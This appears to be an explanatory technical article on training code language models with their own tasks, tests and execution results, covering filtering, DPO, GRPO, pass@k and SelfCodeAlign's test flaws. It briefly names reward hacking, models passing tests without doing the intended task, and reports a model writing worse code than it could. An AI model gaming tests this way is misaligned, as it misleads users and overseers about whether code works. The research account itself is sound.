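# Training code language models on their own instructions, tests and execution results

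## How code models learn from instructions and tests

A code language model is a neural network that writes programs from a description in ordinary language. Developers usually build one in two stages. They first train a base model on a very large collection of public code to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. The base model only learns to continue text and code, so they then train it further to do what a user asks. This second stage is usually instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning on pairs of an instruction and a good response.

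Programmers can write the pairs of tasks and answers, but this is expensive. A stronger model can write them instead, which is called distillation. Since about 2022, researchers have also used self-generated data. The model being trained writes programming tasks, answers them and writes tests for the answers, then learns from the test results. Programming suits this method better than most subjects because running a program gives feedback without human input, such as a pass or fail, an error message or a wrong output. Researchers call this execution feedback. How well the method works depends on how reliably a pass shows that an answer is correct, and on whether what a model learns from its own tasks, which are mostly short functions, carries over to other work.

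### What a base model lacks

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. They called the result Codex, and it was the OpenAI model behind the first version of the GitHub Copilot assistant. GPT-3 solved none of the 164 problems in their benchmark, HumanEval, while the largest Codex model solved 28.8% with one try per problem. With 100 tries per problem, it produced at least one program that passed the tests on more than 70% of the problems.

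So on many problems the model could produce a correct program but usually didn't. For one HumanEval problem, the chance of a passing program was 0.005 per try. At that rate, 100 tries have about a 39% chance of producing at least one passing program. Methods that train a model on its own output depend on these occasional correct programs, which tests can pick out and training can make more common.

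Part of the gap comes from the training objective. Next-token prediction favours code that resembles the training data, and public code contains many mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs. Adding an instruction to write correct code did not remove the effect, which grew with model size. They call this an alignment failure rather than incompetence because the model is able to write better code but doesn't. Similarly, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a coding assistant needs to model common programming mistakes in order to correct them, but that the code it writes should resemble the rarer high-quality code in its training data.

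Code models can also fail to follow instructions at all. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave the CodeLlama models, as Meta had released them, detailed instructions for editing whole repositories, and the models typically returned placeholder text or unrelated code. The researchers had to fine-tune the models on real bug reports and their fixes before they could usefully measure performance on the task.

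In this literature, "aligning" a code model means only getting it to write the program the user asked for. Nobody can check that directly for millions of programs, since what the user meant exists only in the user's head and in a few lines of prose. Researchers instead check whether the program passes a set of tests. Chen and colleagues defend this choice on the ground that human developers judge code the same way. They also tried scoring how closely a program's text matches a reference solution, and found that right and wrong programs got heavily overlapping scores.

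### Test verdicts and their two errors

Take as a task: return the second-largest distinct number in a list. Here is a right program, followed by a wrong one.

```python
def right(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))[-2]

def wrong(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]
```

The right program removes duplicates, sorts what is left and takes the next-to-last item. The wrong program forgets the duplicates.

| Input | Correct answer | Output of `right` | Output of `wrong` |
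| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `[1, 2, 3]` | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `[3, 3, 1]` | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A test pairs an input with an expected output. The test verdict on a program is a pass if the program gives the expected output on every test in the set, and a fail otherwise. If the only test input is `[1, 2, 3]`, the wrong program passes. This is a false positive, meaning that the tests accept a program that does not do the task. Adding the input `[3, 3, 1]` with the expected output 1 makes the wrong program fail.

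A false negative is a correct program that the tests reject. Suppose a test also ignores duplicates and expects 3 for `[3, 3, 1]`. The right program fails and the wrong one passes, so one bad test causes both errors. This matters most when one model writes both the program and the tests, because the same misreading can appear in both, and then their agreement doesn't show that the program is correct. A false negative can also come from a test that requires more than the task does. The task doesn't specify what to do with `[7, 7]`, which has no second-largest distinct number. The right program above stops with an error on that input, so it fails a test that expects `None`, even though the task doesn't require that value.

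Both errors are common in practice, even where people wrote the tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, describe a false positive much like the running example. One HumanEval task asks for the sorted common elements of two lists, without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted the elements and then turned them into a Python set, which does not preserve order, but the benchmark's tests did not expose the error. The researchers built EvalPlus to find such cases. It uses ChatGPT to generate about 30 difficult inputs per task, makes small random changes to them to produce roughly 1,000 more, and compares each program's output with that of a reference solution.

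Almost every score fell across the 26 models tested, with GPT-4 dropping from 88.4% to 76.2%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the old tests beat it on the new ones. The old tests had inflated some models' scores more than others, so subtracting a constant from every score would not have corrected the ranking. Errors were also found in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions, 11% of the total. One of them, meant to check dates, lacked a pair of brackets and so rejected 31 December 1999. Tests that take their expected outputs from a faulty solution like this will reject correct code.

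The best-documented false negatives come from SWE-bench, the benchmark of Jimenez and colleagues, in which a model has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. OpenAI had software engineers screen it in 2024 and published 500 checked problems as SWE-bench Verified. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company went back to 138 of these that its model o3 had not reliably solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the cases:

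- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a particular implementation. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a working fix without that name fails at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked extra functionality. One fix in the mathematics library SymPy had dealt with three separate issues. The task describes one of them, and the tests cover all three.
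- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other faults.

The 138 problems were the hard end of the benchmark, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, even though three engineers had already vetted each problem. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lower error rate, 5–10%, in *SWE-bench Verified*, its guide to running the benchmark.

Adding tests can reduce false positives but not false negatives. A program has to pass every test in the set, so an extra test can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse. If some of the extra tests are wrong, they also add false negatives.

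### A verdict as a filter

The simplest way to train on verdicts is to throw away what fails. The model writes several programs for each task, a computer runs the tests, and supervised fine-tuning continues on the programs that passed. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Write $q$ for the task, $o$ for a program made of tokens $o_1, o_2, \ldots$, and $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ for the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the next token. Training then minimises

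$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q,\,o}\left[\mathbb{1}(o\ \text{passes})\;\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}(o\ \text{passes})$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Without this factor, the formula is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to each token of the example program. The tokens of the task do not count towards the loss.

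*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek on training models for mathematics, describes this objective alongside several others and points out its main limit, which is that failed answers contribute nothing to training. Training reinforces every passing answer equally and never penalizes a failed one. In the running example, if `[1, 2, 3]` is the only test, both programs pass and the model learns to imitate both.

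### A verdict as a label on pairs

Test-based preference learning uses the failures as well. It takes two programs for the same task, one that passes ($o^+$) and one that fails ($o^-$), and trains the model to favour the first. The technique comes from work on chatbots, where human judges compare two replies. The older recipe trained a separate reward model on those comparisons and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither step. Its loss for one pair is

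$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^+ \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^+ \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o^- \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o^- \mid q)}\right]\right)$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Each log-ratio measures how much more or less likely a program has become since training began. The bracket is the difference between the two log-ratios, so it is positive when the passing program has become more likely relative to the failing one.

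The formula follows from the older recipe, which maximises a reward $r$ minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference model. The ideal model for that aim gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)\exp(r/\beta)$. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the task. Comparing two answers to the same task cancels that term and leaves the expression inside $\sigma$, so the model's own probabilities replace the reward model.

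At the start of training the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then makes the right program $e$ times (about 2.7 times) as likely as before and the wrong one $e$ times less likely, the log-ratios are +1 and −1, and their difference is 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls only to $-\log\sigma(0.2)$, about 0.60, because at a low $\beta$ the model has to move a long way from the reference to reduce the loss much. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same change would reduce the loss to 0.31.

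The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two programs' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the passing program and −3 for the failing one also differ by 2 and give the same loss of 0.60, although the passing program has become less likely than it was at the start of training. A low DPO loss therefore does not guarantee that the model writes passing programs more often.

### A verdict as a reward

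In reinforcement learning the model produces an answer, receives a score, and has its parameters adjusted so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *DeepSeekMath* introduced the variant that appears most often in work on code, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each task the model writes a group of $G$ programs. Each program $o_i$ gets a reward $r_i$, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and GRPO turns the reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

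$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

If a model writes four programs and two pass their tests, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, and their standard deviation is also 0.5 if one divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes every token of the passing programs more likely and every token of the failing ones less likely.

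If all four programs pass, or all four fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the task gives no signal about which program was better. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes.) Tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for the current model therefore waste computation, and a method in which the model writes its own tasks has to produce ones that the model solves only some of the time.

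The signal is uneven on tasks where nearly all programs pass or nearly all fail. If one program in four passes, it gets +1.73 and each failing program gets −0.58. If one in eight passes, it gets +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives such tasks extra weight. A false positive therefore does the most damage on a hard task, where the only passing program in a group may be a wrong one that the tests failed to catch.

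The full objective applies the advantage token by token and adds two brakes. Token $t$ of program $o_i$ contributes

$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Training maximises the average of these contributions, taken first over the tokens of each program and then over the programs in the group.

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the program. Clipping removes any gain from pushing that ratio beyond a margin $\varepsilon$, which limits how much one batch of programs can change the model. The last term penalizes the KL divergence, a measure of how far the updated model is from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and set the weight of this term to 0.04.

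GRPO is on-policy, meaning it keeps sampling new programs from the current version of the model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and DPO, in their basic forms, collect programs once, before training starts. *DeepSeekMath* tried to separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of penalising failures, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning worked better with fresh samples than with old ones, mostly late in training, when the model had moved away from its starting point. GRPO outperformed both versions. The experiment used mathematics problems and rewards from a learned model, so the results are only suggestive for code.

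In the running example, one missing test affects the three objectives differently. Suppose a group has two copies of the right program and two of the wrong one, and the only test is `[1, 2, 3]`. All four pass. The filter keeps all four, so the model learns the wrong program along with the right one. DPO has no failing program to build a pair from, and GRPO computes four advantages of zero, so neither learns anything from the task. If one of the wrong programs had crashed instead, the rewards would be 1, 1, 1, 0, and the other wrong program would earn the same +0.58 as the two right ones. Adding the test `[3, 3, 1]`, which the wrong program fails, fixes all of these problems. These errors arise by accident from weak tests, but a model trained with reinforcement learning can also find ways to pass without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking.

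### Measuring what a model has learned

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes a benchmark's hidden tests. Pass@1 is the single-try rate, closest to what a user experiences. One could draw exactly $k$ programs per task and count the successes, but the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ programs that pass, and compute for each task

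$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ programs picked at random from the $n$ are all failures. If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. The shortcut $1-(1-0.3)^2$, which Chen and colleagues show is biased, gives 0.51. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that metrics like pass@k depend heavily on the quality of the unit tests.

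Comparing results at different values of $k$ can show how a model improved. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made the most frequent answer among many samples correct more often but left pass@k roughly unchanged. The paper concludes that training made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, rather than adding fundamental ability.

Four benchmarks recur in the experiments on training from tests. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests, an average of 764 per task, and with its faulty reference solutions rewritten. MBPP+ does the same for MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems that crowd workers wrote with three tests each, and has 35 times as many tests as the original. LiveCodeBench (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of dated programming contest problems, so researchers can restrict testing to problems published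 after a model's training data ends. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 reported issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub. For each issue, the model must write a code change that makes at least one previously failing test pass without breaking the tests that passed before.

A model that improves on one of these benchmarks may not improve on the others. Jain and colleagues compared models' scores on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench and found two clusters. One did well on both benchmarks. The other, mostly fine-tuned open models, did well only on HumanEval, which suggests that fine-tuning had overfitted them to HumanEval-style problems. A gain on HumanEval+ alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at programming in general. SWE-bench differs even more from HumanEval, because a typical fix requires finding a few lines among hundreds of thousands.

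Some of these benchmarks are no longer useful for measuring the strongest models. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that the best HumanEval results exceed 95%. On SWE-bench, the best model in 2023 resolved 1.96% of issues; by February 2026 the best score on the Verified subset was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that subset. Besides the faulty tests, the company had found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. The benchmarks are still useful for comparing a small model before and after a given kind of training, as long as both versions had the same exposure to the problems.

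### Where the methods came from

Before Codex, researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on labelled data for one code task at a time (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence*). With large models, users instead described the task in a prompt, and models needed separate training data to learn to follow instructions.

Much of that data came from other models. *SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano et al., 2024) traces the approach to Self-Instruct, in which GPT-3 saw a few example instructions, wrote new ones with answers, and was then fine-tuned on the result. In 2023 the Code Alpaca project applied this method to programming, but its some 20,000 tasks and answers came from an OpenAI model and were used to train smaller open models, which made the method a form of distillation. In Evol-Instruct, which was used for the WizardCoder models, a strong model rewrites existing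 tasks into harder ones. OSS-Instruct, the method behind Magicoder, makes the tasks more varied by having GPT-3.5-Turbo write them with random snippets of open-source code as inspiration.

Wei and colleagues list two drawbacks of distillation. The terms of service of commercial models may forbid it, and it requires a stronger model, so it cannot help developers of the strongest models. The alternatives looked poor at the time. Applying Self-Instruct to code without a stronger model had given worse results than training on natural examples, such as GitHub commits paired with their commit messages. None of these methods depended on running the answers to check whether they worked.

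In a separate line of work, Chen and colleagues ran code to select training problems. In 2021 they gathered about 50,000 problems with tests from programming contests and open-source projects. They sampled 100 programs from Codex for each problem and dropped the problems that none of the programs solved, reasoning that these were either too hard or so vague that their tests would reject valid answers. They then fine-tuned on existing reference solutions to the remaining problems. Fine-tuning raised the largest model's score on HumanEval from 28.8% to 37.7%.

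In 2022, CodeRL brought test results into reinforcement learning. In their survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) report that it combined graded penalties with a learned critic, a second network that scores programs. They identify sparse feedback as the main difficulty of learning from execution. When almost every program fails, pass-or-fail results provide little information, and graded penalties are one way to learn more from the failures.

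Also in 2022, Patrick Haluptzok, Matthew Bowers and Adam Tauman Kalai had language models write their own programming puzzles. Each puzzle is a short Python function that returns `True` for a valid answer, and solving it means writing code that produces such an answer. The researchers ran the solutions in an interpreter and kept the ones that worked. Fine-tuning on these more than doubled the test accuracy of the open models in the study. The puzzle itself checks the answer, so there is no separate test that could be wrong. However, the method covers only tasks whose answers a short program can verify. Most user requests are written in prose and need separately written tests, which the base model writes in SelfCodeAlign.

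## SelfCodeAlign: instruction tuning on a model's own tested answers

SelfCodeAlign, which Wei and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, extends the approach of Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai from puzzles to tasks written in ordinary English. A base model writes the tasks, answers them and writes tests for its answers. It then trains on answers that passed the tests when run. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, except that the model also writes the tests.

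The main experiment used CodeQwen1.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. The scores below are from 2024, and current models score much higher.

### From a seed function to a training pair

The pipeline starts from The Stack v1, a large collection of permissively licensed code from GitHub. Wei and colleagues extracted every top-level Python function that had a docstring, a short description at the start of the function. They then filtered these 5,359,051 functions down to 248,934. Each function had to return a value, so that tests could later check it. It also had to pass a type checker and could not contain a prompt or solution from the benchmarks. The researchers used StarCoder2-15B, another open base model, to remove functions with poor docstrings. Finally, they kept one function from each group of near-duplicates.

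From here on, the model that will be trained writes all the text. It learns the format of each step from worked examples in the prompt. The researchers prepared 21 examples, each with a seed function, a list of concepts, a task, an answer and tests. The prompts for concepts and tasks contain eight examples, and the prompt for answers contains one.

One of the outputs that Wei and colleagues publish starts from this seed, shown here without its docstring:

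```python
def get_email_domain(email):
    return "www."+email.split("@")[-1]
```

1. **Concepts.** The model lists the programming ideas in the seed. Here it found domain extraction from email addresses, URL manipulation and string manipulation.
2. **Task.** The model writes a new task from the concepts, without seeing the seed again. The prompt also contains a difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and a category (function, class or program), both chosen at random. In this case the model asked for a class called `EmailProcessor`. It should extract the domain from an email address, split a URL into its parts, search a string for a pattern, and check that a URL is valid and can be opened in a browser.
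3. **Answer and tests.** The model writes an explanation with code and continues directly with tests. It does this several times per task, with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7), so each sample contains an answer and that answer's own tests. One test here was `assert EmailProcessor.extract_domain('test@example.com') == 'example.com'`.
4. **Execution.** A sandbox, which is a sealed-off environment with common Python packages, runs each answer against its tests. The pipeline discards the answers that fail and picks one of the others at random for the training set.

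The seed only provides a theme. For instance, it puts "www." in front of the domain, but the answer does not. The example also shows that an answer can pass when its tests cover only part of the code. For the method that opens a browser, the model wrote only a comment that it was not testable, so the tests would have missed any mistake in that method.

Each finished training pair consists of a task and its answer. In the main experiment, the researchers also added tests that followed a certain format to the task text half of the time, to make the tasks more varied. The full set of seeds produced about 74,000 pairs. With 37,000 seeds and four A100 graphics processors, CodeQwen, a small model, needed seven hours to generate its data and half an hour to train on it. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, the largest model in the study, needed 83 hours for the generation alone.

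### Large gains on short functions, smaller gains elsewhere

Training on the 74,000 pairs raised CodeQwen's pass@1 on HumanEval+ from 45.7% to 67.1%. That put it ahead of Meta's CodeLlama-70B-Instruct, which is ten times larger and scored 65.2%. Wei and colleagues also trained the same base model on OctoPack, a set of GitHub commits and human-written conversations. OctoPack had been the best available instruction data made without a stronger model or new human annotation.

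| Benchmark | Task | Base model | OctoPack data | Own data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval+ | short functions | 45.7 | 50.6 | 67.1 |
| MBPP+ | short functions | 60.2 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| EvoEval | HumanEval problems rewritten by GPT-4 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 43.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | contest problems since September 2023 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 22.4 |
| ClassEval | whole Python classes | 23.0 | 21.0 | 27.0 |
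| DS-1000 | data science with seven libraries | 32.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| CanItEdit | edits to existing code | 38.4 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

The model's own data gave the best score in every row, but the gain on HumanEval+ was much larger than any other. On DS-1000, training on the model's own data raised the base model's score by 6.7 points and training on OctoPack data raised it by 5.8, so most of the gain doesn't depend on anything special about self-generated data. On CanItEdit, the improvement over the base model was only 0.6 points. The trained model got better at fixing bugs (34.7% to 37.4%) and at improving existing features (34.9% to 37.2%), but worse at adding new ones (45.6% to 42.4%).

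The ClassEval results are similarly mixed. After training, the model completed four more classes out of 100, but its score on individual methods barely changed, from 52.8% to 52.6%.

One would roughly expect this from the training data. The seeds are single Python functions that return a value, and the researchers cut training examples off at 1,280 tokens. HumanEval+ problems are very similar to these functions, while editing a file or using a data science library is less like them. The results also fit the pattern that Jain and colleagues saw in fine-tuned open models, which did much better on HumanEval than on LiveCodeBench. Still, the transfer to other tasks was weak rather than negative, at least on average.

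Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model, CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, scored higher than the SelfCodeAlign model, with 77.7% on HumanEval+ and 47.1% on DS-1000. Alibaba did not disclose its training data, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from a stronger teacher, human-written answers or something else.

An earlier version of the pipeline produced StarCoder2-Instruct, which started from StarCoder2-15B. According to its model card, BigCode's *starcoder2-15b-instruct-v0.1*, execution filtering left about 500,000 answers, and removing duplicates reduced these to 50,000. The model scored 63.4% on HumanEval+, where Wei and colleagues measured 37.8% for its base model. BigCode, an open research collaboration, warns that the model was trained mainly on Python tasks that execution can verify, so it may be weaker in other languages and may ignore instructions about output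 format. The formatting problem is unsurprising, since a test of a function's return value doesn't check how the rest of the reply is laid out.

### How much the test filter added

SelfCodeAlign trains a model on tasks and answers the model generated itself, using tests to filter the answers. To separate the effect of filtering from that of training on self-generated data, Wei and colleagues generated a smaller dataset from 37,000 seeds and varied only how they selected the answers.

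| Answers used for training | Pairs | Share that passed their tests | HumanEval+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.7 |
| Failing answers only | 15,600 | 0% | 57.9 |
| Random answers | 15,600 | 24.2% | 61.6 |
| Random answers | 27,700 | 24.1% | 61.6 |
| Passing answers only | 15,600 | 100% | 65.2 |

Training on answers that passed their tests gained the model 19.5 points over the base model. Training on randomly selected answers gained 15.9 points, even though three quarters of them had failed their tests, and training on only failed answers still gained 12.2.

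So most of the improvement on HumanEval+ did not come from execution feedback. The most likely explanation is that much of what the base model had to learn was to answer requests with complete, self-contained programs. Buggy answers can teach this nearly as well as correct ones. Later experiments deliberately trained models on their own untested code.

The filter appears to help. Scores were lowest with failing answers, higher with random ones and highest with passing ones. Nearly doubling the number of random answers made no difference, so quantity doesn't explain the filter's advantage. But passing answers beat random ones by 3.6 points, or six problems out of 164, which could partly be chance.

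The experiment also can't show how much a *correct* filter would add, because correct answers can fail their tests. Another published output is a class called `WordNet`, which stores words and their definitions. One of its tests checks that the collection contains the word "grape", but only a different test adds that word. Python's testing framework sets up a fresh collection for each test, so even a correct class would fail.

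An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that 40 of 100 answers are correct, and that half of the correct answers and a tenth of the wrong ones pass the model's tests. Then 26 answers pass, close to the real rate of 24%, and 20 of them are correct. Another 20 correct answers are among the 74 that fail. The "passing answers only" training set would then be 77% correct, and the "failing answers only" set 27% correct. The real proportions are unknown, but if they are anything like these, the 7.3-point gap between the two groups understates the value of correct answers.

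The filter selects tasks as well as answers. A task stays in the dataset only if at least one of its answers passes, which removes tasks that are too hard or too unclear for the model. The random sets seem to have kept those tasks. Only 15,600 of the 27,700 tasks had a passing answer, so a random answer drawn only from these 15,600 should pass about 43% of the time. The smaller random set had a pass rate of 24.2%, the same as the larger one, which suggests that the researchers drew it from all tasks. Some of the 3.6 points may therefore come from better tasks rather than better answers.

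There is other evidence that the quality of the tasks matters. When the model wrote tasks directly from the seed functions, without listing concepts first, the score dropped from 65.2% to 59.8%, a bigger loss than from removing the test filter. For example, one seed checks whether a line starts with the character `>`, which marks a new item in a certain data format. Directly from this seed, the model wrote a task for a function that determines whether a line starts a new sequence item. The task never mentioned the character, so nobody could solve it from its description. With the concept step, the model wrote a task for a class that checks whether a string starts with a given prefix, which is clear enough to solve. The choice of seeds mattered less, as using random code snippets instead of the filtered functions gave 64.0%.

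All of these comparisons use HumanEval+, the benchmark on which the method worked best, so they don't show whether the filter helps on data science or code editing. The full run had almost five times as many filtered pairs as this experiment but scored only 1.9 points higher.

### A model's own data against a teacher's

If much of the gain comes from learning how to respond, a model might not need a stronger teacher. To test this, Wei and colleagues had five base models each generate a dataset with the same pipeline, then trained models on their own data and on each other's. The table shows HumanEval+ scores. Each column is a model being trained, with its score before this training in brackets, and each row is a source of data. Both are ordered from the weakest base model to the strongest, and bold marks results with a model's own data.

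| Data written by | StarCoder2-3B (27.4) | Llama-3-8B (29.3) | StarCoder2-15B (37.8) | DeepSeek-Coder-33B (44.5) | CodeQwen1.5-7B (45.7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCoder2-3B | **35.4** | – | – | – | 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.1 | **42.7** | – | – | 54.9 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 39.0 | 40.2 | **55.5** | – | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 53.0 | **65.9** | 59.1 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 40.2 | 43.3 | 57.3 | 62.2 | **65.2** |

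Every model improved when trained on its own data. In all four cases where the next stronger model could act as teacher, the student did better with its own data, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. A much stronger teacher could reverse this. StarCoder2-3B reached 42.1% with data from DeepSeek-Coder-33B, compared with 35.4% with its own.

The results are less consistent between these extremes. DeepSeek-Coder-33B and CodeQwen had almost the same base score, yet StarCoder2-15B lost 2.5 points when trained on DeepSeek-Coder-33B's data and gained 1.8 when trained on CodeQwen's. A teacher's base score is evidently a poor predictor of how useful its data will be.

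Wei and colleagues attribute the advantage of training on a model's own data to the data's distribution. A model already gives fairly high probability to text it wrote, so training on that text requires small changes. A teacher's answers also contain unfamiliar habits of style and structure, which the student has to learn along with whatever is better about the code. This explanation is plausible, but the learning rate and dataset size also varied. The researchers used a learning rate of 1e-5 for a model's own data and 2e-5 for data from other models, after finding that each worked best for that kind of data. The datasets ranged from about 11,000 pairs for Llama-3-8B to 16,000 for CodeQwen.

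The last column shows that CodeQwen improved with every teacher, including StarCoder2-3B, whose own base score was 18 points lower. CodeQwen probably learned little about programming from such a weak model, but it could still have learned what an answer to an instruction looks like from thousands of examples. The filter experiment suggests the same explanation.

A second comparison used commercial teachers. All four datasets contained 74,000 pairs, and CodeQwen1.5-7B was the student each time.

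| Source of the data | HumanEval+ |
| --- | --- |
| Evol-Instruct, with GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.1 |
| OSS-Instruct, with GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.6 |
| SelfCodeAlign tasks, answered by GPT-4o | 65.9 |
| SelfCodeAlign tasks, answered by CodeQwen | 67.1 |

In the last two rows, training on CodeQwen's answers beats training on those of GPT-4o, a much stronger model, by two problems. The comparison changes both the teacher and the filter, though. GPT-4o wrote one answer to each task, which wasn't tested, while CodeQwen wrote several and the pipeline kept one that passed the tests. In the smaller experiment the filter added 3.6 points, three times the difference here, so filtered answers from GPT-4o might well have done better.

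GPT-4o's dataset benefited somewhat from the filter, since it used tasks that CodeQwen had already answered with passing code. Wei and colleagues conclude that a weaker model with more checking can produce better answers than a stronger one. A fair test would need a fourth dataset, with several answers per task from GPT-4o and the same execution filter. The existing comparison shows that in 2024, a developer who could not use GPT-4o's output for legal reasons lost little or nothing on this benchmark by training a model on its own output instead.

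### When an answer and its tests share a mistake

The method's main weakness is that each answer and its tests come from the same sample, so both can contain the same misreading of the task. The filter never runs an answer against tests from another sample, so it only checks whether the answer passes the tests generated with it.

The published outputs include several cases of this. One task asks for a function that counts the *non-overlapping* occurrences of one string in another. In "abababa", the string "aba" occurs twice without overlap, at the beginning and at the end. The model's code moves forward one character at a time and also counts the occurrence in the middle. Its test contains the same mistake:

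```python
assert count_substring_iterative("abababa", "aba") == 3
```

The wrong program passes the test, and a correct one would fail. Here the error began in the task, which the model also wrote and which includes an example giving 3 as the expected result. The task, program and test are consistent with each other, but all three are wrong.

In another case, DeepSeek-Coder-33B wrote a clear instruction for a function that sets an object's attribute to `None`, but the answer stores the original value and restores it later. The tests check that the original value is there at the end but never change it in between, so a function that did nothing would also pass. A third task, from Llama-3-8B, requires a set of unique numbers, but both the code and the test use a list. In Python a set never equals a list, so an answer that followed the instruction would fail that test.

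These examples don't show how common the problem is. Wei and colleagues mention incorrect tests as a limitation and call for research on generating valid ones. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) provide more direct evidence in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five recent models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten solutions to each task in three Python benchmarks. They kept solutions that ran but gave wrong results, and discarded any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, because those faults would be too easy to find. For each task, they took the subtlest remaining fault and asked the model to write tests.

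Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently of the code. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the difference. Konstantinou and colleagues point to two causes. First, the same model tends to misread a task in the same way twice, whether it writes the code or the tests first. Second, a language model conditions each token on the text before it, so faulty code in the context makes the tests more likely to repeat the fault. The difference between 14% and 25% measures the second cause.

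SelfCodeAlign puts the tests directly after the answer, which is the worse of the two arrangements. The 14% figure doesn't apply directly to it, because the study selected faults that were hard to find and used models that had already been instruction tuned. Even weak tests will catch the many wrong programs that fail in obvious ways. But the wrong answers that pass are likely to be subtly wrong, and a model trained on them learns the mistakes as if they were correct.

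Sampling more answers per task may not help much either. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared wrong solutions to 200 problems from the Japanese contest site AtCoder by which official tests each solution passed and failed. Most pairs of model-written solutions had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same pattern of passes and failures. Solutions from a single model were even more alike, while human contestants made a wider variety of mistakes. If most of a model's samples contain the same mistake, a passing answer chosen at random will usually contain it too.

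Zhang and colleagues found more variety when they combined solutions or tests from different models. That suggests using a second model to write the tests, although SelfCodeAlign would then rely on outside help. They also note that when a model writes both the input and the expected output for problems like these, most tests are wrong. They therefore had models write only the inputs and took the outputs from official solutions. SelfCodeAlign can't do the same because its model invents its own tasks, which have no official solutions.

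### InverseCoder, from code to instruction

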